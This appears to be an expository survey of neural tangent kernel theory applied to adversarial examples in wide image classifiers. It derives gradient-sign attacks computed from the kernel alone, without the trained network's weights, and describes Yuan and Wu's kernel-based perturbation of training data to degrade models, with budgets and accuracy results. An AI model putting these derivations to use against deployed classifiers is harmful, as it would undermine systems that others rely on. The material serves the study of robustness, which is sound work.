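# Neural tangent kernel analyses of adversarial vulnerability in wide networks

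## What is the neural tangent kernel, and when does a wide network behave like it?

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function of two inputs that measures how much a training step on one changes a neural network's output on the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that it stays fixed during training when the network's layers are infinitely wide. Training such a network then amounts to kernel regression, an older statistical method whose solution has an explicit formula. This formula attracted researchers who study adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that an accurate classifier gets them wrong) because its derivative with respect to the input shows which small changes move the prediction most. How well this analysis applies to networks used in practice depends on how closely they follow the kernel, and many do not follow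 it closely.

### Adversarial examples and attacks

In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) define an adversarial example for a classifier f as an input x̃ that f misclassifies even though it lies close to an input x that f correctly labels y. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Under an l∞ budget, no single coordinate may change by more than ε. Image researchers often set ε = 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps in each colour channel of each pixel. Under an l2 budget, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation may not exceed ε. The two scales are very different. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates, and changing them all by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 length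 of 1.74.

The attacker wants the permitted perturbation η that raises the classifier's loss L the most. For a neural network this is a non-convex problem with no general solution, so attackers fall back on the gradient. To first order, η changes the loss by ∇ₓL · η. If each coordinate of η can be at most ε in size, the best choice is to move every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction its own partial derivative points:

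x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

This one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015. Under an l2 budget, the same argument gives a step of length ε along the gradient itself. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves the input back to the edge of the budget whenever a step overshoots.

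Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A figure means little unless the attack is named, because a weak attack misses adversarial examples that a stronger one would find. Robust accuracy under FGSM is therefore only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbation in the budget.

### Kernel regression

A kernel K(x, x′) is a symmetric function that scores how similar two inputs are, with the technical condition that no matrix of its values has a negative eigenvalue. Given n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, written X for short, and their labels Y, kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ). The n × n table of kernel values between training inputs is the kernel matrix K(X, X). If it is invertible, requiring f to hit every label exactly gives α = K(X, X)⁻¹Y, and so

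f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y.

Every kernel K has an associated space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). It contains all sums Σᵢ αᵢ K(·, zᵢ), for any points zᵢ, and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ K(zᵢ, zⱼ), and a function's value at x equals its inner product with K(x, ·). The kernel regression solution f is the minimum-norm interpolant, the function of smallest norm among all those in the space that fit the training data exactly. Its squared norm is YᵀK(X, X)⁻¹Y. If another function g in the space also fits the data, then g − f is zero at every training input, so it is orthogonal to each K(xᵢ, ·), and hence to f, which is a weighted sum of them. By Pythagoras, ‖g‖² = ‖f‖² + ‖g − f‖², so g has a larger norm than f.

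The kernel determines what a small norm implies about a function. In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) study fully connected networks with at least two hidden layers and the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers by zero. They show that the RKHS of the corresponding NTK coincides with a Sobolev space, where the norm measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to a certain order. A small norm in this space means a smooth function, which might help robustness. The interpolant may still have to be steep, because its norm is the smallest only among functions that pass through every training label, including noisy ones. Kernel ridge regression instead penalizes the norm and accepts some error on the training data.

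### From a network to its kernel

Let f(x; w) be a network with a single output and weights w, and let w₀ be the random weights it starts from. Near w₀, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇_w f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀).

The right-hand side is a linear model whose features are the network's parameter gradients. It is linear in the weights but not in x, because these gradients can depend on x in complicated ways.

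Next, train the network on the squared loss with a very small learning rate λ, so that the discrete steps blur into a continuous flow. The weights move according to

dw/dt = −λ Σᵢ ∇_w f(xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

By the chain rule, the output at any input x, whether or not it is in the training set, moves according to

df(x)/dt = −λ Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where Θ(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x′).

This Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The error on each training example xᵢ changes the prediction at x in proportion to Θ(x, xᵢ), the inner product of the parameter gradients at the two points. The only approximation so far is the small learning rate. In an ordinary network, Θ depends on the current weights, so it changes during training. The empirical NTK is the kernel computed from an actual finite network at a given moment of training.

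If Θ stays constant, the equations can be solved. Suppose the network's output is zero at the start. On the training inputs, the error f_t(X) − Y obeys a linear differential equation with solution −exp(−λΘ(X, X)t) Y. Putting this into the equation for a general x and integrating over time gives

f_t(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−λΘ(X, X)t)) Y.

As t grows, the exponential term vanishes, leaving kernel regression with the kernel Θ. A very wide network trained to convergence therefore ends at the minimum-norm interpolant, even though the loss contains no norm penalty.

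A randomly initialized network starts with nonzero output, which adds a term to the formula above. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) derive this term in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. It averages to zero over random initializations, so the formula gives the mean prediction. Hou and colleagues remove the term with a "mirror initialization", in which the model is the scaled difference of two subnetworks that start with identical weights.

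### What stopping early does

The time t in the formula matters for more than speed. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the eigenvectors of Θ(X, X) and μ₁, …, μₙ its eigenvalues. The prediction then splits into n separate pieces:

f_t(x) = Σᵢ [(1 − exp(−λμᵢt)) / μᵢ] · Θ(x, X)vᵢ · (vᵢᵀY).

The factor vᵢᵀY is the component of the labels along vᵢ, and the bracket is its weight, which rises from 0 to 1/μᵢ during training. When μᵢ is large, the weight stays modest and settles quickly. When μᵢ is tiny, the final weight is so large that it greatly amplifies even slight label noise along vᵢ, but the weight takes a very long time to reach that value. At time t the bracket is at most λt, however small μᵢ is. Stopping early therefore limits the weights of the small-eigenvalue directions and barely changes those of the large-eigenvalue directions, much as a ridge penalty does.

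The eigenvalues of real data are spread widely enough for this to matter. Jacot and colleagues took 512 handwritten digits from MNIST and approximated the limiting kernel with a network 10,000 neurons wide. The three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. According to the formula, when training has fitted 99% of the labels' component along the top eigenvector, it has fitted about 10% and 8% of the components along the next two. Several hundred other directions have smaller eigenvalues and are fitted even more slowly.

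In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) projected the labels of two-class MNIST and CIFAR problems onto the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. True labels had most of their weight on the top eigenvectors, which training fits fastest, while random labels spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors, so networks took longer to fit random labels. The same analysis bounds the error on new, clean inputs by roughly √(2YᵀΘ(X, X)⁻¹Y / n), where YᵀΘ(X, X)⁻¹Y is again the squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolant. The bound gives no guarantee for perturbed inputs.

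### The kernel of a two-layer network

For one simple architecture the kernel fits on a line. Consider a ReLU network with m hidden neurons,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(wᵣ · x, 0),

in which each output weight aᵣ is +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed, and training changes only the first-layer weights wᵣ. The gradient with respect to wᵣ is aᵣx/√m if neuron r is active on x, meaning that wᵣ · x is positive, and zero otherwise. The inner product of the gradients at x and x′ is therefore x · x′ multiplied by the fraction of neurons that are active on both inputs. As m grows, this fraction approaches the probability that a random Gaussian direction makes an acute angle with x and with x′ at once. That probability depends only on the angle between the two inputs, and the kernel is

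Θ(x, x′) = (1/2 − angle/(2π)) x · x′.

For inputs of length 1, the kernel equals 1/2 when the two inputs are identical, 1/6 when they are 60 degrees apart and 0 when they are perpendicular. If no two training inputs are parallel, the kernel matrix is invertible and the network can fit any labels. The kernel of a deeper network has no one-line formula, but Jacot and colleagues give a recursion that computes it layer by layer from the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights.

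Training the output weights as well would add a second term to the kernel, the average over neurons of the product of their activations on x and x′. Training only the output weights, with the first layer frozen at its random values, leaves just that second term and gives the random features model. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, write it as f(x) = φ(Vx) · θ, where V is a fixed random matrix with k rows, φ is the activation function and θ holds the k trainable weights. Theorists often use this model because it is exactly linear in θ, so its kernel is constant at any width. However, it differs from the NTK model. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018) points out that gradient descent reaches zero training loss whether one freezes the first layer or the output layer, but the resulting prediction functions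 differ, so a proof that one model is adversarially vulnerable does not establish whether the other is.

### When a network stays close to its kernel

A network is in the kernel regime, also called lazy training, when its NTK hardly changes during training. This happens mainly when the network is wide, its output and initial weights are suitably scaled, and the learning rate is small.

A wide network can fit the data with only a small change to each neuron. In the two-layer network above, each neuron's contribution to the output is scaled by 1/√m. If each weight vector moves by an amount of order 1/√m, the m contributions can together change the output by order 1, which is enough to fit the labels. Because each weight vector moves so little, few neurons switch between active and inactive on any given input, and the gradients that make up Θ stay close to their initial values. Lee and colleagues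 proved a general version of this result for networks whose hidden layers all have width n. If the limiting kernel matrix has smallest eigenvalue μ_min > 0 and largest eigenvalue μ_max, and the learning rate is below 2/(μ_min + μ_max), then the difference between the outputs of the network and its linearization stays of order 1/√n throughout training.

Such proofs can require impractically large widths. The convergence theorem of Arora and colleagues for two-layer networks requires a width that grows like the seventh power of the number of training examples, which is 10²¹ for a thousand examples, before other factors are included. In experiments, much narrower networks behave like their linearized models. Lee and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers, each 2,048 neurons wide, on 256 CIFAR images, and the linearized model closely tracked its outputs, its loss and even individual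 weights. The same was true of a residual network with 1,024 channels trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set. The error shrank with width and grew with the amount of data, so whether a network counts as wide depends on the dataset.

Width is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a network to behave like its tangent kernel. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that essentially any smooth parametric model trains lazily if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large constant. The weights then need to move only slightly to fit the labels, so the model stays where its linearization is accurate. In a two-layer network of width m, the factor in front of the sum over neurons sets this scale. The network becomes lazy as m grows if the factor is 1/√m. With 1/m, each neuron has to move a substantial distance to have any effect,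 and training remains nonlinear even at infinite width.

The alternative to lazy training is feature learning, in which the network's internal representation and its NTK change substantially. Karkada (2024), in the tutorial *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, places both on a single scale. If training must be stable and every layer must contribute, the only remaining choice for a wide network is how much its hidden representations change. Their relative change shrinks as 1/√n with the width n at the NTK end of the scale, and does not shrink at the other end, called the maximal-update parameterization (μP). Finite networks can fall anywhere between the two.

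Feature-learning and lazy networks differ in what they can learn. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) studies networks that must judge whether two symbols are the same or different. The feature-learning networks reached the best achievable accuracy after training on enough distinct symbols, while the lazy ones relied on statistical associations that took far more data to learn. There is some dispute about the vocabulary, as *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that even lazy networks can have meaningful features that evolve, depending on how features are defined. For robustness, the distinction that matters is still whether the kernel itself changes during training.

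In early experiments on image benchmarks, networks were less accurate in the lazy regime than with ordinary training. Chizat and colleagues reported 89.7% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a widened VGG-11, a convolutional network, and 61.7% for the same network in the linearized regime. For a widened ResNet the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. Part of the gap came from poor optimization, since the linearized networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on their own training images. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, instead solved the kernel regression exactly, and the NTK of an 11-layer convolutional network reached 77%. This was about 5 or 6 points below comparable finite networks trained without batch normalization or data augmentation. The kernel therefore models some networks reasonably well, but not the ones that perform best. A theorem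 about the robustness of the kernel model is exact for that model, but whether it holds for a practical network has to be tested.

### Sensitivity

Robust accuracy depends on a particular attack and a particular dataset, which makes it awkward to prove theorems about. Bombari and colleagues work instead with the sensitivity of a model f at a test input z,

S(z) = ‖z‖ · ‖∇f(z)‖,

where both norms are Euclidean and the gradient is with respect to the input. Suppose the attacker may add a perturbation Δ whose length is at most a fraction δ of the length of z. To first order,

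|f(z + Δ) − f(z)| ≈ |∇f(z) · Δ| ≤ ‖∇f(z)‖ · δ‖z‖ = δ · S(z),

and the attacker attains the bound by pointing Δ along the gradient.

Measuring Δ relative to z makes perturbations comparable across image sizes. If pixel values lie in a fixed range, the norm of an image with d pixels grows like √d, and so does the norm of a perturbation that shifts every pixel by the same small amount. Their ratio δ therefore stays constant as d increases, so a fixed δ corresponds to a fixed amount of visible change per pixel. The labels also stay fixed, at say +1 and −1, so for the perturbation to stay harmless, δ · S(z) must remain small compared with 1. Since δ is constant, S(z) must stay bounded as d grows.

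Suppose δ is 0.05. If a model has S(z) = 3 at every dimension, the perturbation shifts its output by at most about 0.15, which is too little to flip a confident prediction. If S(z) instead grew like √d, it would be 28 for a 784-pixel MNIST digit and 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. The same relative perturbation could then shift the output by 1.4 and 2.8, enough to move a prediction of +1 below zero. Random noise of the same length would typically shift the output less, by a factor of about √d, because a random direction in d dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. A model can therefore be robust to random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

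Sensitivity is a local, first-order quantity, so it does not determine whether there is an adversarial example near z. The gradient may be steeper a little further from z, or the prediction at z may be far enough from the decision boundary that a large gradient does no harm. Sensitivity is useful for kernel models because it can be computed explicitly. In the formula for f_t(x), only Θ(x, X) depends on x, so the gradient is a weighted sum of the kernel gradients ∇ₓΘ(x, xᵢ). The weights, Θ(X, X)⁻¹(I − exp(−λΘ(X, X)t))Y, depend only on the training data, the kernel and the stopping time. The sign of the gradient gives the direction for a one-step attack.

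## Can adversarial examples be computed from the kernel without the trained network?

Adversarial examples can be computed from the kernel alone if the network stays close to its kernel. The kernel formula gives the network's input gradient without using trained weights, so an attacker can compute the perturbation before anyone trains the network. Tsilivis and Kempe derived this attack and found that it fooled wide two-layer networks about as well as attacks computed from the networks' own weights. Its usefulness against modern classifiers is much more doubtful.

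### Deriving the attack

Take two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Kernel regression outputs a real number f_t(x), whereas attacks usually maximize a classification loss. Tsilivis and Kempe therefore pass the output through a sigmoid, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and treat σ(f_t(x)) as the model's probability for class +1. Writing ŷ = (y + 1)/2 turns the labels into 1 and 0, and the cross-entropy loss is

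L = −ŷ log σ(f_t(x)) − (1 − ŷ) log(1 − σ(f_t(x))).

The derivative of σ(u) is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), so most factors cancel in the gradient with respect to the input:

∇ₓL = (σ(f_t(x)) − ŷ) ∇f_t(x).

Because σ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the bracket is negative when y = +1 and positive when y = −1. FGSM uses only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient, so the size of the bracket drops out and the attack becomes

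x̃ = x − yε · sign(∇f_t(x)), where ∇f_t(x) = ∇ₓΘ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−λΘ(X, X)t)) Y.

The step lowers the output if the correct label is +1 and raises it if the correct label is −1. With two classes, an attacker could find the same perturbation without the cross-entropy loss by expanding f_t(x + η) to first order in η and choosing the η that moves the output fastest towards the wrong sign.

The perturbation is optimal only to first order, since f_t is not linear in x. An attacker could use PGD instead, but would have to recompute the kernel gradients at every step.

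With k classes the model has k outputs, f_{t,1} to f_{t,k}. Each is its own kernel regression with the same kernel, fitted to labels that are 1 for its class and 0 for all others. A softmax turns the outputs into probabilities p_r = exp(f_{t,r}(x)) / Σₛ exp(f_{t,s}(x)), and differentiating the cross-entropy gives

η = ε · sign( Σ_{r≠y} p_r (∇f_{t,r}(x) − ∇f_{t,y}(x)) ).

This pushes the input away from its correct class y and towards every wrong class r, in proportion to p_r. These proportions are nearly equal in practice, because regression outputs stay close to 0 and 1. If a ten-class model outputs 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, the softmax gives the correct class a probability of only 0.23 and each wrong class 0.085. Tsilivis and Kempe also derive a version that targets only the wrong class whose lead over the correct class can increase the most in a step of size ε. They saw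 little difference between the alternatives in practice.

### What the attacker needs

To use the formula, an attacker needs the training inputs X, their labels Y, and the kernel Θ, which can be computed from the architecture and the scale of the initial weights. Unless training runs to convergence, the attacker also needs λt, the learning rate times the training time. The formula also includes the label y of the image under attack. An attacker who doesn't know y can use the sign of the kernel's prediction instead, which gives the same perturbation whenever that prediction is correct.

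The kernel attack does not require the trained weights, the random seed or any access to the network. Some other attacks also work without the weights, but they query the target and estimate its gradient from the answers. Transfer attacks instead compute a perturbation on a substitute network that may also fool the target. In the usual version, as *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines it, the attacker has full access to the substitute and sends the target no queries. The kernel attack therefore saves no queries compared with an ordinary transfer attack. It avoids training a substitute, but it requires the target's training set.

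| Attack | Target's weights | Queries to target | Trained substitute | Target's training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM or PGD on the target | needed | not needed | not needed | not needed |
| Query-based attack | not needed | needed | not needed | not needed |
| Transfer from a substitute | not needed | not needed | needed | helpful |
| Kernel attack | not needed | not needed | not needed | needed |

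### An example with two training points

The whole calculation fits on a page for the two-layer ReLU network with a trained first layer, whose kernel is Θ(x, x′) = (1/2 − angle/(2π)) x · x′. Let the training set consist of x₁ = (1, 0) with label +1 and x₂ = (0, 1) with label −1. Both points have length 1 and they are perpendicular, so the kernel matrix is ½I and its inverse is 2I. At the end of training the prediction is

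f(x) = 2Θ(x, x₁) − 2Θ(x, x₂).

Take the test point x = (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to x₁ and has the correct label +1. It makes an angle of 0.6435 radians with x₁ and 0.9273 radians with x₂. The two kernel values are 0.3181 and 0.2114. The prediction is f(x) ≈ 0.213, which is positive, so the model classifies the point correctly.

The gradients of the two kernel values with respect to x are

∇Θ(x, x₁) ≈ (0.4740, −0.1019) and ∇Θ(x, x₂) ≈ (−0.0573, 0.4288).

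Twice their difference is ∇f(x) ≈ (1.063, −1.061). The signs are (+, −) and the label is +1, so the attack lowers the first coordinate and raises the second:

x̃ = (0.8 − ε, 0.6 + ε).

To first order, the output falls by (1.063 + 1.061)ε = 2.124ε and reaches zero at ε = 0.2132/2.124 ≈ 0.1004. The exact threshold is ε = 0.1, by symmetry. The perturbed point is then (0.7, 0.7), which makes equal angles with the two training points, so the two kernel values cancel and f is zero. Any larger ε flips the label. The linear estimate is off by 0.4%, even though the perturbation is a large fraction of the input.

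In this example, both eigenvalues of the kernel matrix are 1/2, so f_t(x) is f(x) multiplied by 1 − exp(−λt/2), and the gradient points the same way throughout training. On real data, the eigenvalues differ widely, so the direction of the attack changes during training.

A budget of 0.1 is not small for a point with two coordinates. Images are easier to attack because the first-order change in the output is the budget ε times the sum of the absolute partial derivatives over all coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 coordinates and a budget of 8/255, the attacker can shift the output by 1 if the partial derivatives average about 0.01 in size.

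### The transfer experiment

Tsilivis and Kempe tested the attack on this two-layer architecture, with widths of 1,000 and 10,000 neurons. They drew the initial first-layer weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.01. The tasks were ten-class digit recognition on the full MNIST training set and telling cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images of each. They trained the networks on the squared loss by full-batch gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.01, for 100,000 epochs, and repeated the training with three random seeds. The l∞ budget was 0.3 for MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

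They first measured the cosine similarity between the loss gradient of a trained network and that of the kernel prediction at the corresponding time. In their plots, it ranges from roughly 0.86 to 0.96 for cars and planes, and from 0.70 to 1.00 for MNIST. Two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so the gradients agree very closely. An l2 step along the kernel's gradient achieves a fraction of the best possible first-order effect equal to the cosine similarity.

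The effectiveness of the sign attack depends on which signs the kernel gets wrong. Let q be the share of the network's total absolute gradient that falls on coordinates with wrong signs. The kernel attack then achieves a fraction 1 − 2q of the first-order effect of the network's own FGSM attack. Wrong signs are most likely on coordinates where the gradient is close to zero, and these contribute little to q, so an attacker can get many signs wrong and still do nearly as much damage.

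The accuracy figures are consistent with this. Throughout training, the kernel perturbations lowered the networks' accuracy by about as much as the networks' own FGSM perturbations did, and by the end both drove robust accuracy to 0%. Guessing between two classes would give 50%, so 0% on cars and planes means the attacks reliably pushed images across the decision boundary. The MNIST result is less informative because the perturbation budget is nearly ten times larger than for CIFAR-10 and robust accuracy is shown on a scale of only 0% to 2%. Two attacks of rather different strength could both have lowered accuracy that far.

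The comparison has other limits. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, describe the kernel attack as almost equal to PGD, but this experiment compared it with FGSM, a weaker, one-step attack computed from the networks. Tsilivis and Kempe also matched epoch 1,000 to a time t in the kernel formula by hand and assumed that the two grow in proportion from there. The comparisons during training therefore depend on one number taken from the trained networks. An attacker who had never seen the network would have to derive t from the learning rate and the number of epochs, or assume that training had converged.

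### Why attacks transfer between random seeds

Researchers knew for years before the kernel analysis that adversarial examples computed on one network often fool another. For wide networks of the same architecture, the kernel offers a simple explanation. The seed determines the initial weights but does not affect the limiting kernel or the training data. Networks trained from different seeds therefore approximate the same function f_t and have similar input gradients. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the gradients of such networks differed very little and all clustered around the kernel's gradient.

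The cosine similarities indicate how well such attacks should transfer. Suppose the gradients of two networks each have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the kernel's gradient, an angle of about 26 degrees. The angle between the two networks' gradients is then at most 52 degrees, so their similarity is at least 0.62. If their deviations from the kernel are unrelated, their similarity is about 0.9² = 0.81. The kernel is then a better substitute for either network than the other network is, because its prediction averages out the randomness of the initial weights. *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers* (2024), which concerns neural networks in radio receivers, also associates better transfer with a higher cosine similarity between the gradients of substitute and target.

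Transfer between different architectures is harder to explain because each architecture has its own kernel. Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that the layer-by-layer recursion for fully connected kernels might explain transfer between networks of different depths. Their transfer experiment does not test this, since all the networks in it have two layers.

### Perturbing the training data instead

A year earlier, Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, used the same kernel formula to attack training rather than a finished classifier. In their scenario, the owner of a set of images wants to publish them in a form that is useless for training. The owner keeps the labels and adds a small perturbation to every image, chosen so that a network trained on the result does badly on clean images. Normally, each candidate perturbation would require training a new network and differentiating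 through every training step. The formula for f_t makes this unnecessary because it gives the predictions on held-out images as an explicit function of the training images. Yuan and Wu followed the gradient of the held-out loss for ten steps, with perturbation budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

Unlike Tsilivis and Kempe, Yuan and Wu tested their perturbations on standard deep networks. They computed the perturbations using the kernel of a small convolutional network. Training on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images reduced the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 91.9% to 33.3%, and that of a DenseNet-121 from 92.7% to 37.8%. Both results used a small t, which aims the attack at the early part of training. When Yuan and Wu let t go to infinity, the ResNet-18 still reached 81.5%, because training stopped long before the attack would have taken effect.

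This success is weaker evidence for the kernel approximation than it seems. Hapuarachchi and Xiong fitted a logistic regression to the perturbed CIFAR-10 images and got 99.8% training accuracy, compared with 48.0% on clean images. The perturbations evidently contain a simple cue to the label that even a linear model can learn, so a deep network could learn it and neglect the real content of the images without following the kernel at all. Such a cue cannot fully explain every attack of this type, since logistic regression reached only 48.8% on another one they tested, almost the same as on clean images.

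Yuan and Wu's method also protected images less effectively than a competing method in later tests by Hapuarachchi and Xiong. A ResNet-50 trained on images protected by Yuan and Wu's method reached 55.3% test accuracy, compared with 30.8% for the competing method. Adversarial training, in which the user trains on inputs perturbed against the current model, largely removed the protection. A VGG-19 network trained this way reached 83.4%, compared with about 85% on clean data.

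### How far the "training-free" claim goes

Tsilivis and Kempe liken their method to a "training free" substitution attack. The attacker doesn't have to train a network, which avoids gradient descent and its randomness, but still has to fit a model to the whole training set. Computing Θ(X, X)⁻¹Y is kernel regression, and the fitted regression serves as the substitute model.

Fitting a small dataset takes little compute or memory. The kernel matrix for 10,000 car and plane images has 100 million entries, or 0.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. Its size grows with the square of the number of images, reaching about 14 gigabytes for 60,000 images and 6.6 terabytes for the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet. The attacker solves the linear system only once, but must then compute n kernel gradients for every image under attack, each with as many coordinates as the image. This is easy for a two-layer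 network, whose kernel has a one-line formula. Tsilivis and Kempe say that the derivatives take a lot of computation for deeper architectures, and that they therefore visualized features only for fairly simple models. Where no formula for the kernel exists, they propose averaging the empirical NTK over several random initializations and differentiating it automatically, which requires still more computation.

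Perturbing the training data takes even more computation, because the kernel matrix changes with every step of the attack and the gradient has to pass through its inverse. To keep this manageable, Yuan and Wu divided CIFAR-10 into blocks of 4,000 images and optimized each block separately, which took about 5 hours in all. Smaller blocks were faster but made the attack much less effective. When the attack used the kernel of a fully connected network, a ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed data reached 39.7% test accuracy with blocks of 4,000 images, 49.6% with 1,000 and 80.3% with 100. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite a later comparison under equal conditions in which the kernel method took 5.2 hours, even though it avoids training a network, while an attack that used an ordinary pretrained network took about half an hour.

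The more serious restriction is the kernel regime itself, since the transfer experiment used only two-layer networks set up to stay in it. Tsilivis and Kempe say that the comparison with white-box attacks still needs an in-depth study across architectures, kernels and datasets. The method may not carry over to practical networks. Loo, Hasani and colleagues found in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (2022) that the kernel of a ResNet-18 moves rapidly away from its initial state during the first epochs. An attacker could use the kernel from later in training, but would then need the partly trained weights, which the method was meant to do without.

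Recent research has done little to extend the attack. In their 2026 review, Hapuarachchi and Xiong identify only two attacks built on the NTK, one by Yuan and Wu and one by Tsilivis and Kempe. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) uses the NTK to analyse how fine-tuning responds to corrupted training data, but does not compute attacks from it. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) uses NTK theory to justify predicting a model's input gradient from its hidden state, which makes attacks faster but still requires the trained model.

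## Which kernel eigenfunctions are robust and which are not?

The kernel prediction is a sum of terms, one for each eigenvector of the training kernel matrix, and these terms differ greatly in robustness. Tsilivis and Kempe measured each term separately and found that those with the largest eigenvalues tended to keep some accuracy under attack. Many terms with smaller eigenvalues predicted the class of clean images but failed on perturbed ones. These measurements gave concrete form to the older idea that adversarial examples exist because some patterns predict the label well but are easy to reverse with a small perturbation.

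### Predictive but fragile features

The idea of a useful non-robust feature comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Such a feature correlates with the label on clean inputs, but a perturbation within the budget can cancel or reverse the correlation. A classifier trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps, including patterns that people cannot see.

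In their main experiment, the only helpful cues in the training images were adversarial perturbations. They took each CIFAR-10 image, chose a target class, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, almost every label in the new training set looks wrong. When the target classes were random, a new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. When the target class was a fixed function of the original class, the figure was 43.7%. The second test is harder because the visible content of every training image does not match its label, so a network that relied on visible content would do worse than chance.

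They also used an adversarially trained network to build a version of the training set that kept only the features this network used. Ordinary training on these images produced some robustness, but later measurements suggest that the gain is small at standard perturbation budgets. *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) trained a ResNet-18 on the same dataset and attacked it with PGD. Robust accuracy was 9.6% under an l2 budget of 0.5 and 1.3% under an l∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 0.4% and 1.0% after training on ordinary images.

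Two responses narrowed the original claim. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the perturbations also contain faint robust cues, which could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target version. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks, and a new network cannot learn to classify from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats such "adversarial bugs" separately, as blind spots of one set of weights. Kernel theory cannot describe these blind spots because the limiting kernel predictor is the same for every random seed, so it can only describe features that networks trained on the same data share.

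### Usefulness and robustness as accuracies

Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness as correlation with the label. Tsilivis and Kempe use accuracy instead, which extends more naturally to many classes. For labels of +1 and −1, a feature is any function φ from inputs to real numbers. It is ρ-useful if

P(sign φ(x) = y) = ρ,

and γ-robust if

P(sign φ(x + δ) = y for every permitted perturbation δ) = γ.

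When a feature is used alone as a classifier, ρ is its clean accuracy and γ is its robust accuracy. The feature is useful if ρ is higher than the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, which is 0.5 for two balanced classes and 0.1 for ten. A useful feature is non-robust if γ is zero or very close to zero.

This standard of robustness is lenient. A feature that correctly classifies 90% of clean images but only 10% of perturbed ones would still count as robust, even though an attacker can flip it on most images. The measured value of γ is therefore more informative than the label "robust".

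Both definitions allow a case described in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019). Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a useful, non-robust feature, even though its fragile part predicts nothing. As Ilyas and colleagues replied, such mixtures cannot explain the fixed-target experiment. The perturbation would flip only the useless part, so a network trained on the perturbed images would associate the useful part with the wrong class and fail on the test set.

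### Splitting the prediction into eigenfeatures

In a trained network, it is hard to say what the separate features are. In the kernel model, they follow from the formula. Let v₁, …, vₙ again be the eigenvectors of Θ(X, X) and μ₁, …, μₙ the eigenvalues. At the end of training the prediction is f(x) = Σᵢ f⁽ⁱ⁾(x), with

f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = μᵢ⁻¹ Θ(x, X) vᵢ vᵢᵀY.

Each f⁽ⁱ⁾ is an eigenfeature. The factor Θ(x, X)vᵢ is the sum of the similarities between x and the training inputs, weighted by the entries of vᵢ. With enough data, the leading eigenfeatures approximate eigenfunctions of the kernel. Averaging an eigenfunction against the kernel over the data distribution only rescales it.

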